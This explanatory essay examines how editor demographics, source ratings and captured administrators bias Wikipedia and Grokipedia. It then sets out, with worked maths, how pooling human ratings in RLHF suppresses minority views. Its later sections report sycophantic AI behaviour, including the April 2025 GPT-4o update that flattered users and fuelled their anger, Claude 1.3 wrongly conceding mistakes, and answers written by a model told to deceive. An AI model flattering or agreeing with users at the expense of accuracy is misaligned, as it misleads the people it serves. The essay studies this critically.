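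A shortage of women among editors may affect which articles exist, even if every sentence in them is accurate. About 20% of English Wikipedia's biographies are of women, up from around 15% in late 2014, the year before volunteers began a project to write more. Equal numbers would not be the right standard, because far fewer women than men held public office or university posts in the past. But Wikipedia's rules can add to the imbalance. In 2018 an editor rejected a draft about the physicist Donna Strickland, who won a Nobel Prize later that year, because its references did not show that she was important enough for an article. The editor was applying a rule that a subject needs independent published coverage, so women scientists whom journalists overlook also go without Wikipedia articles.

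Geography has a similar effect. *How article category in Wikipedia determines the heterogeneity of its editors* reports that the more closely an article's subject concerns one country, the larger the share of its editors who come from there. Those editors probably know more about the subject, but they may also share a national view of it. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes a comparison of Wikipedia articles about Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army killed thousands of Bosniaks in 1995. The Dutch article concentrated on the fall of the town, which Dutch peacekeepers had been guarding. The English article described a massacre and the Bosnian one a genocide, while an early Serbian version played down the killings. Adding more editors from the same country would probably have made each version more stable without making the versions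 agree more.

Political slant can enter through the choice of sources. English Wikipedia's editors keep a list that rates often-discussed sources, with grades such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted". As of 2025, it rated CNN as generally reliable but Fox News as generally unreliable on politics. The list is not strictly binding. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that it covered only 880 websites. Sources with one of those three grades made up only about 16% of Wikipedia's citations. The share is presumably higher in articles about current politics, where the ratings matter most.

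Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia in 2001 and left the following year, is one of its most persistent critics. In his *Nine Theses on Wikipedia* (2025), he argues that what editors call consensus is often the view of whoever prevails, and that source ratings exclude conservative and religious outlets. He wants to abolish the source blacklists, identify Wikipedia's most powerful editors by name, and allow competing articles on the same subject. Competing articles would preserve disagreements that the present system hides, but readers would have to decide which version to trust.

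Defenders, including Sanger's fellow co-founder Jimmy Wales, reply that editors rate sources on their record of accuracy, not their politics. The list also rejects left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats. On this view, a neutral encyclopedia should reflect the balance of good evidence, even if that evidence favours one party.

Yang and Colavizza tested part of that defence in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*. They found that Wikipedia has a moderate but systematic preference for news sources with liberal audiences, even after controlling for the sources' factual reliability, so reliability doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern. But an outlet's audience is only a rough guide to what it publishes, and a Wikipedia article can take fair statements from a slanted source.

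In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2024) found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia articles to mention right-wing public figures in more negative terms than left-wing ones. Editors may have been unfair, or they may have accurately described worse conduct. No study can distinguish between these explanations by counting positive and negative words without checking the events behind them.

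More recent evidence suggests that the slant is more social than economic. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate how favourably Wikipedia portrayed 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. Politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration got slightly more favourable articles. Their parties' economic policies made no significant difference. Together, nine measures of party ideology and the choice of model explained about 6% of the variation in the ratings. If the models share a liberal bias, however, their ratings may understate Wikipedia's.

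### When a small group controls the pages

The process failed badly in the Croatian edition. Kharazian and colleagues describe how a small group of administrators introduced far-right bias and disinformation from at least 2011 until 2020. The administrators reverted other people's edits and blocked those who objected. Croatia's fascist government murdered tens of thousands of people at Jasenovac during the Second World War, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". Other major editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

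People outside the group noticed the problem early. Regional media reported it, and in 2013 Croatia's education minister advised pupils not to use the Croatian edition. But the group controlled the normal means of correcting the edition. By 2020, largely through the efforts of volunteers, many of the administrators had lost their powers and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders. The Wikimedia Foundation's assessment, which called the episode "project capture", came out only in 2021.

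That assessment partly blamed the existence of separate editions for closely related national languages, which lets people with one national viewpoint gather in each. Kharazian and colleagues note that the Serbian edition was in the same position but largely avoided the Croatian edition's problems. Based on interviews with editors of both, they suggest the Croatian edition fared worse because it was an attractive target, let few people into positions of power in its early years, and relied on personal relationships more than formal rules. Two editions are too few to prove this. Still, the number of editors alone doesn't explain the outcome, since the Croatian edition averaged 181 active editors a month and a handful of administrators could overrule them.

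The Scots edition became unreliable without anyone taking control of it. In August 2020 a Reddit user revealed that one American teenager, who did not speak Scots, had written a large share of its articles. He had started at 12, and much of his work was English with altered spellings. A crowd should remove this kind of idiosyncratic bias, but for about seven years hardly anyone who knew the language was checking. After the Reddit post, Scots speakers organised sessions to correct the articles, and volunteers rewrote or deleted thousands of them.

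English Wikipedia has far more editors, but only a few of them may know or care about a given subject. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, the historians Grabowski and Klein (2023) accused a small group of editors of distorting articles about Poland during the Second World War. They said the group exaggerated how much Poles had helped Jews, played down Polish antisemitism and relied on fringe sources. One of their examples was a false claim that Germans had gassed 200,000 Poles at a camp in Warsaw. It stayed on Wikipedia for 15 years, until 2019.

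Some of the accused editors published detailed replies. One, the sociologist Piotr Konieczny, argued that Grabowski and Klein had made factual mistakes, quoted selectively, and relied on the account of an editor whom Wikipedia had banned for harassment. These replies weaken the claim that a group distorted the articles on purpose more than they weaken the evidence of errors, since the Warsaw claim was false whoever was responsible for it.

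English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel elected by editors, opened a case about the dispute without waiting for a complaint. In May 2023 it barred a few editors from the subject, which Klein considered inadequate. The committee rules only on editors' conduct, so it could not decide which history was right. But articles on the subject already had to use high-quality sources, mainly academic ones, which at least makes weak claims easier to remove.

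The committee's January 2025 ruling on Israel and Palestine followed years of argument. Administrators had referred the matter to the committee after failing to settle repeated complaints about editors' conduct. The committee barred eight editors, from both sides, from articles about the conflict. It also created a penalty that limits an editor to a third of her edits in this area, which should reduce the influence of people who edit about little else. Journalists had separately reported that pro-Palestinian activists were coordinating edits on the chat service Discord.

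The ruling didn't end the argument about content. In November 2025 Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote that the article "Gaza genocide" was not neutral because it stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide. Many editors disagreed, citing the conclusions of scholars and human rights organisations. Wales could not simply impose his view, so he has much less power over an article than xAI had over Grok's answers. But his limited power doesn't show whether he or the editors were right.

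### An encyclopedia with one author

Musk's xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, with its model Grok in place of the volunteers. The two are hard to compare because much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles within days of the launch, and 56% carried a notice that the text came from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were also copies, including one about an Indian power station that reproduced a grammatical mistake. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, also found articles copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, and found problems with accuracy and sources where Grokipedia's text differed from Wikipedia's.

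*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles with Grokipedia's versions. About a third of Grokipedia's versions were very similar to Wikipedia's. The rest were longer and harder to read, and averaged 21 references per thousand words, compared with 35 on Wikipedia. The news sources they cited were on average further to the right than Wikipedia's but still mostly left-leaning. The shift to the right was strongest in articles on religion, history, and literature and art.

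An earlier version of the paper, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), suggests that this concentration might reflect a deliberate decision by Grokipedia's creators. Nobody outside xAI can check this, because the company has not published the instructions it gave the model.

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared all the citations, using the Wikipedia editors' ratings of sources.

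| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

This comparison partly measures agreement with Wikipedia's own editors, which puts Grokipedia at a disadvantage. But website ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result: 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations went to websites rated at least 0.6 out of 1, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never did, though that is a tiny number among millions of citations. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, but did this research independently.

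xAI has since changed the articles a great deal. Those that Vlahos and colleagues examined had shrunk from an average of about 15,500 words to 6,500 by March 2026. The four models they used as judges, Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek, rated 39% of these articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's articles on the same people. Every judge found more bias in Grokipedia, including Grok, though it saw the smallest difference.

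Ideology also explained much more of the variation on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, about 22% compared with 6%. Politicians from economically right-wing parties got more favourable articles, while those from parties that support gay rights got less favourable ones. The judges differed on how common bias was, with Claude rating only 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. Nobody has yet checked their ratings against people's. The researchers had based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, but when they removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

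This doesn't fit easily with the finding by Koch and Posztos that Grokipedia moves conservatives to the right and liberals to the left. But the two studies cover different politicians, and Vlahos and colleagues asked whether an article favours its subject, while Koch and Posztos asked whose side its author seems to be on. An article that criticised a liberal senator for not being liberal enough would be unfavourable to its subject, but its author would seem to be on the liberal side.

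In Republicans' biographies, Koch and Posztos found more signs of a conservative author but hardly any more of a liberal one. For example, Wikipedia reports that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law restricting abortion, and Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". In Democrats' biographies, both kinds of language increased by about the same amount, so the average did not change. Biographies can therefore average near zero and still contain a lot of opinionated writing.

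When readers suggested corrections to Grokipedia, the model at first usually accepted or rejected them within minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that it stopped reviewing suggestions around 24 April 2026. In a sample of 34,519 pages with suggestions, they found none that the model had accepted or rejected in the following three months, and 13,002 were still waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the text.

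Before the freeze, the model had accepted about three quarters of factual corrections. Thirteen people had made 42.6% of all human suggestions. But readers couldn't change an article without the model's approval. When SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, went public in June 2026, several readers asked Grokipedia to mention it, and their requests were still in the queue in August. A Wikipedia reader could have added the news directly, or asked another editor to add it if the page was protected.

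## What happens to minority views when ratings are pooled?

Wikipedia's editors can argue about a disputed sentence and often settle it by including both views. People who rate a chatbot's answers never meet, and a formula combines their choices. This can help the chatbot avoid mistakes that some raters made, but it can also make a minority's view almost disappear when raters disagree because their values differ.

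### From choices to scores

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. Answer A advises telling her, and answer B advises staying out of it. The developer shows both answers to 1,000 raters, and 700 prefer A.

To turn such choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward, r, and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is:

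P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Here exp(r) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. The probability is 50% if the two answers have equal rewards and 73% if A's reward is one point higher.

The developer looks for the rewards that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. With only this pair of answers, the best fit gives A a probability of exactly 70%. This requires exp(r_A − r_B) to equal 7/3, so the gap between the rewards is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. In practice the reward model is a neural network that calculates rewards from the text, so it can also score answers nobody has rated.

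The formula gives each answer one reward for all raters, so it treats the 1,000 raters as interchangeable people who would each choose A seven times out of ten. But 700 people who would always choose A and 300 who would always choose B produce the same data, and so the same reward gap of 0.85. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that most existing methods assume people's preferences are similar enough for one reward model to represent them.

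### From scores to answers

The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with higher rewards. She usually subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the base model, meaning the chatbot as it was before this stage, because otherwise it might learn odd answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. If training works perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to:

base probability × exp(b × reward)

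The number b measures how strongly the chatbot is optimised, and a smaller penalty means a larger b. Suppose the base model gives A and B equally often. At b = 1, A's probability is 7/3 times B's, so the chatbot gives A 70% of the time, which matches the raters. At b = 3, the ratio is (7/3)³, or about 12.7, and A's share rises to 93%.

| Strength of optimisation | Raters split 70 to 30 | Raters split 51 to 49 |
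|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 70% | 51% |
| b = 3 | 93% | 53% |
| b = 10 | 99.98% | 60% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

The raters are the same in every row, but stronger optimisation makes the chatbot's answers nearly unanimous even though the raters disagree. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, this has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, with b = 3 equivalent to a temperature of one third. The two effects also combine. Even if the developer tunes at b = 1 and keeps the 70–30 split, sampling at a low temperature will make the chatbot give answer A nearly every time.

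### Preference collapse

In the extreme case, the chatbot virtually ignores the minority's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this preference collapse. The last row of the table shows one way this can happen. Without a penalty, the best strategy is always to give the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of raters prefer it.

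The penalty prevents this but introduces a different bias, because it pulls the chatbot back towards the base model. If the base model gave answer A 90% of the time, tuning at b = 1 would raise that to 95%, although only 70% of raters prefer A. If the base model gave A only 10% of the time, the same tuning would raise it to 21%, so the chatbot would give the answer preferred by the minority of raters in most conversations. The people who wrote the original training text therefore still influence the result, and if the base model never gives an answer, tuning will not introduce it, however many raters prefer it.

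Xiao and colleagues prove that this bias remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Developers often stop earlier, which the researchers say reduces the bias but can't eliminate it.

To see how lopsided base models are, they generated two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two fairly small models, and compared the answers' probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest length may be responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so falls rapidly as the answer gets longer.

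If so, we can learn little about opinions from these measurements. A long answer that advises telling the friend may be millions of times less probable than a short one that gives the same advice. To find out whether an opinion had disappeared, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways of expressing it.

Xiao and colleagues tested a different penalty, one that encourages varied answers. In theory, it makes the chatbot match the reward model's split, but by their measure it reduced the mismatch by only 29% in one model and 41% in the other.

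Some evidence suggests that real chatbots lose variety in this way. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary of the results, models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of more than 99%. Those models are now several generations old. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reports further experiments, but says only that standard tuning "might" make a model's spread of answers less like the population's. A poll question with fixed options is also quite different from an ordinary request for advice.

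### Strength of feeling

A choice between two answers shows which one a rater prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A compared with B, while 40% lose 10. On average, A leaves people 3.4 units worse off than B does. But if everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company builds a chatbot to help American students apply to college, and asks its users which answers they prefer. Most users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This saves most users a little time, but a poorer student who doesn't hear about the grants may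 be unable to afford college.

The researchers use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income. They prove that when hidden context varies, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. For the proof, they assume that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the reward model can give any answer any score.

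With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same winner as a majority vote, but with three it may not. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Answer B wins only 40% against A but always beats C, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A. A minority can therefore get its favourite answer if most other people rank it second. A would have won if the developer had never generated answer C, so the result depends partly on a choice of answers that raters don't control.

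Pooled ratings can partly reflect how strongly people feel if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each rater's own choices in the first example follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Those who gain 1 from A would choose it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 would almost always choose B. Answer A would then get 44% of the choices and lose. But this information would disappear if the developer trained her raters to pick the slightly better answer every time, which she might well do to get reliable data.

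Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit using only comparisons. Asking for scores instead would help, because ordinary regression on people's scores does recover their average. But people use scales differently, so someone who gives 90 out of 100 may not care more than someone who gives 70. The researchers also note that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it caters to whichever group has the most extreme preferences.

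### How much a minority loses

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove what they call an impossibility result. A chatbot trained on everyone's pooled choices must score at least a certain amount lower than one tuned only for a particular group, when both are scored with that group's own reward model. This minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences differ more from everyone else's, as its share of the pool shrinks, and as optimisation gets stronger.

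The proof assumes that raters belong to distinct groups, that a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, and that training reaches the exact optimum. The "impossibility" is only that a single reward model can't exactly match two groups that want different things, so at least one group must lose something. The proof doesn't show whether the loss is large enough for users to notice.

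In the paper's first experiment, the researchers pooled choices from two simulated groups and used them to tune GPT-2 to write film reviews. The majority, 80% of the pool, wanted positive reviews of any length, while the minority wanted short reviews, whether positive or not. The tuned model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

In this case the minority lost because of the aggregation rule, not because the two groups wanted incompatible things. A short positive review would have pleased everyone, and the researchers' own method, which repeatedly adjusts the model to help whichever group is currently worst off, produced reviews of that kind.

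In a second experiment, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. They varied the groups' proportions and measured how often a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

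Tossing a coin would give 50%. Most of the minority's loss came when its share of the pool fell from half to a third, so a pooled reward model can become useless to a group even when that group isn't tiny.

The researchers also tuned a larger model, Tulu2-7B, on three such datasets and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers before and after tuning. With ten majority raters for each minority rater, the tuned model won about 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards but only about 45% by the minority's, so tuning seems to have left the minority slightly worse off. With only 50 prompts, the result for any one dataset could easily be due to chance, but all three showed the same pattern. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4 was following written instructions about what to prefer, whereas real groups overlap more and their members disagree with one another.

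### Who the raters are

Pooled ratings can include a minority view only if at least one of the raters holds it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to recruit a varied pool for PRISM, a public dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person filled in a survey, then held up to six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they lived.

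Up to four of 21 models answered each participant's opening message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to her. The study collected 8,011 conversations and about 68,000 scored answers. The researchers linked every score to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it, so others can study what different pools of people would have preferred.

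Survey respondents agreed much more about how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, fluent or helpful than about whether it should reflect their own values. The first three qualities had average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting their own values had an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Pooling is therefore likely to work better for factuality, fluency and helpfulness, where most people already want roughly the same thing. But people's survey answers corresponded only weakly to the reasons they later gave for preferring one model, so the survey is an imperfect guide to what they would reward.

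Even this pool was far from representative of humanity. It skewed towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English, as in OpenAI's 2025 exercise. Only the British and American samples were meant to match their countries' populations by age, ethnicity and gender, and including them gave those two countries extra weight.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the make-up of the pool of raters affects the finished model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot answers on gender-related subjects and gave each answer five ratings, for qualities such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, making 27,375 ratings in all. The answers all came from the same set, written by a model without safety training.

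Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a type of regression that normally measures changes in the odds of a higher rating, so the ratings themselves probably differed by much less.

The researchers then tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on different groups' ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Tuning on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 percentage points. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'. So the make-up of the pool affected the scores,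 though not by much.

These results don't show that one group's ratings produce better models, because the emotional awareness scores came from GPT-4o-mini, whose standard may be closer to that of liberals or White Americans. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but this addresses the problem only if the other groups would accept the experts' standard.

### When disagreement is noise

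Some of the minority ratings lost in pooling are mistakes, because raters misread questions, get tired and press the wrong button. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which trained raters disagreed with one another, or with the researchers, in 23% to 37% of cases. If 300 of the 1,000 raters chose answer B by mistake, moving from 70% to 93% brings the chatbot closer to what people want. The same effect let a model trained on weak chess players avoid many of their blunders.

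Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers in the same order as their average benefit if the random part of people's judgements is independent and equally spread for every answer. The two orders can differ when the spread varies between answers, as it does with Pell Grants, which matter enormously to some students and hardly at all to others.

The counts of 700 and 300 can't show whether raters chose carelessly or had firm preferences, but asking the same people again could. If every rater chose A at random seven times in ten, a rater's two choices would match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If 700 people firmly preferred A and 300 firmly preferred B, the choices would always match. Raters would have to forget their first answer for this to work well. Some people also hold firm views for bad reasons, which this test wouldn't detect.

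Another approach is to check whether people with something in common make similar choices. Random mistakes shouldn't depend on politics or ethnicity, so the differences that Ali and colleagues found between groups are evidence that some disagreement is real. But most of the disagreement was within groups. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and also among men. The other groups ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. The disagreement within groups could be noise or could come from differences in personality and experience that these categories don't capture.

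The same study tested what happens when a developer treats disagreement as noise and removes it. About three people rated each answer. The table shows how much toxicity fell after tuning, as a fraction of the full scale.

| What the researchers used for tuning | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | 0.146 |
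| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Their experiment seems to support this, since a majority vote was hardly better than asking one person. But the average did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment is better evidence against majority votes than against averaging. If the ratings are 2, 2 and 5, a majority vote discards the 5, which an average still reflects. Using only unanimous answers also left much less data, which may explain why that method worked so badly. A fall in toxicity doesn't show that the minority's view survived either, because a rater who thought the original answers were harmless may like the less toxic model less.

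Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context from the choices alone. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number, and they calculate how much of the variation in rewards depends on the answers. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. With one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two without labeling which was which.

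The method therefore detected that the raters were applying different standards, but it can't distinguish this from careless rating, because both make people's choices harder to predict from the text. Chakraborty and colleagues go further by grouping raters by which of several reward models best predicts their choices. After four rounds, the procedure had put every simulated rater in the right group. It needs a record of who made each choice and would probably do less well with people who don't fit neatly into two groups.

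Developers can also ask raters for reasons, as Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups. Language models wrote prompts on topics from local online discussions, such as religion, language and work, and generated three answers to each. Three raters separately judged whether each answer was acceptable and briefly explained why. The researchers removed flawed and incompletely rated prompts, which left 107. For 85 of these (79%), most raters accepted at least two of the answers. The researchers argue that keeping only the most popular answer discards others that people also support.

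The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The researchers found that people who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. They also didn't train a reward model, which would have given a nearly tied answer a nearly equal reward. Whether the chatbot then dropped that answer would depend on b.

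The study shows that a forced choice can make people appear to disagree when they don't. In 70% of cases, participants accepted more than one answer to the same prompt. If they had been allowed only one, the data would have recorded a preference between answers they considered acceptable.

Raters' written reasons are more informative than counts of their choices. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence date. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Sabah and Sarawak did not join it to form Malaysia until 1963. If most raters choose 1957, a reward model can't distinguish a rater who chose 1963 because they misremembered the date from one who was thinking of Sabah. A sentence of explanation from the rater would usually make the reason clear.

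## Can pooled feedback strengthen a bias that most people share?

People generally like to hear that they are right. Most users who show a chatbot a business plan are a little more likely to press thumbs-up for praise than for a list of problems. Because they share this bias, pooling their ratings doesn't cancel it. A chatbot that learns from the ratings may become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy.

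### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). OpenAI admitted a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

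OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

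The ratings may not have been the only cause, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed in combination. The company reported no test that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside it can tell how much the ratings mattered.

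Before the release, OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' response and release the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

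A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test largely measured how much people liked the model's answers, which the training had also rewarded. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and how much people used the product. More users would have made that measurement more precise. The expert testers were few, but they judged the model against OpenAI's Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

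### Do raters prefer agreement to accuracy?

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had looked for this bias in raters two years earlier. Their paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), began by showing that five chatbots of the time were sycophantic. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

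They then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which people had chosen the answer they found more helpful. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A statistical model used these labels to predict people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

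To test accuracy directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote answers that either agreed with the user or corrected the user's mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

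Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. They were not the people who held the misconception, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. But they were not allowed to look anything up, and each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts by a model instructed to deceive, which made it more persuasive than most chatbot answers. The paper suggests pooling more people's judgements as one remedy. This should work for misconceptions that most raters recognise, but adding raters to a majority vote would make the wrong choice more certain when a misconception fools most of them.

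Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and depends on who is rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was in three public datasets. The table compares the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
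|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in the third. This was often the right choice, because the user's claim was true. But people also strongly preferred answers that agreed with some false claims. When users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won.

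Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that chatbots learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. They suggest that more representative pools of raters may help. That is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so we can't tell from comparing them whether the raters' diversity made the difference. The researchers add that a dataset full of true claims could still do harm, because a model may learn that agreement earns a reward in general.

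### How 55% becomes 88%

A slight preference can have a large effect if the developer optimises strongly for it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model agrees with him half the time and corrects him half the time. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, the Bradley-Terry method gives it a reward about 0.2 higher than the correction's (ln(0.55/0.45)). Tuning then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(b × reward), where b is the strength of optimisation. The last column shows the results for a base model that agrees only 1% of the time.

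| Strength of optimisation | Base model agrees 50% of the time | Base model agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| b = 3 | 65% | 1.8% |
| b = 10 | 88% | 7% |
| b = 20 | 98% | 36% |

Adding raters only measures the 55% more exactly, which makes the chatbot's sycophancy more predictable. With 100 raters, the measured share will fall between 50% and 60% about two thirds of the time. At b = 10, the chatbot could then agree from 50% to 98% of the time, so a chatbot trained on a small pool may avoid the problem by luck. With 10,000 raters, the measured share will usually be between 54.5% and 55.5%, and the chatbot will agree 86% to 90% of the time.

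The values of b are only illustrative, and a developer who also rewards accuracy can offset the effect. The calculation is the same whatever causes the shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long periods of work under stressful conditions may change what raters reward in similar ways. If so, checking whether raters agree with one another wouldn't reveal the problem. The paper proposes ways to test this but has no results yet.

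### When agreement rises and when it falls

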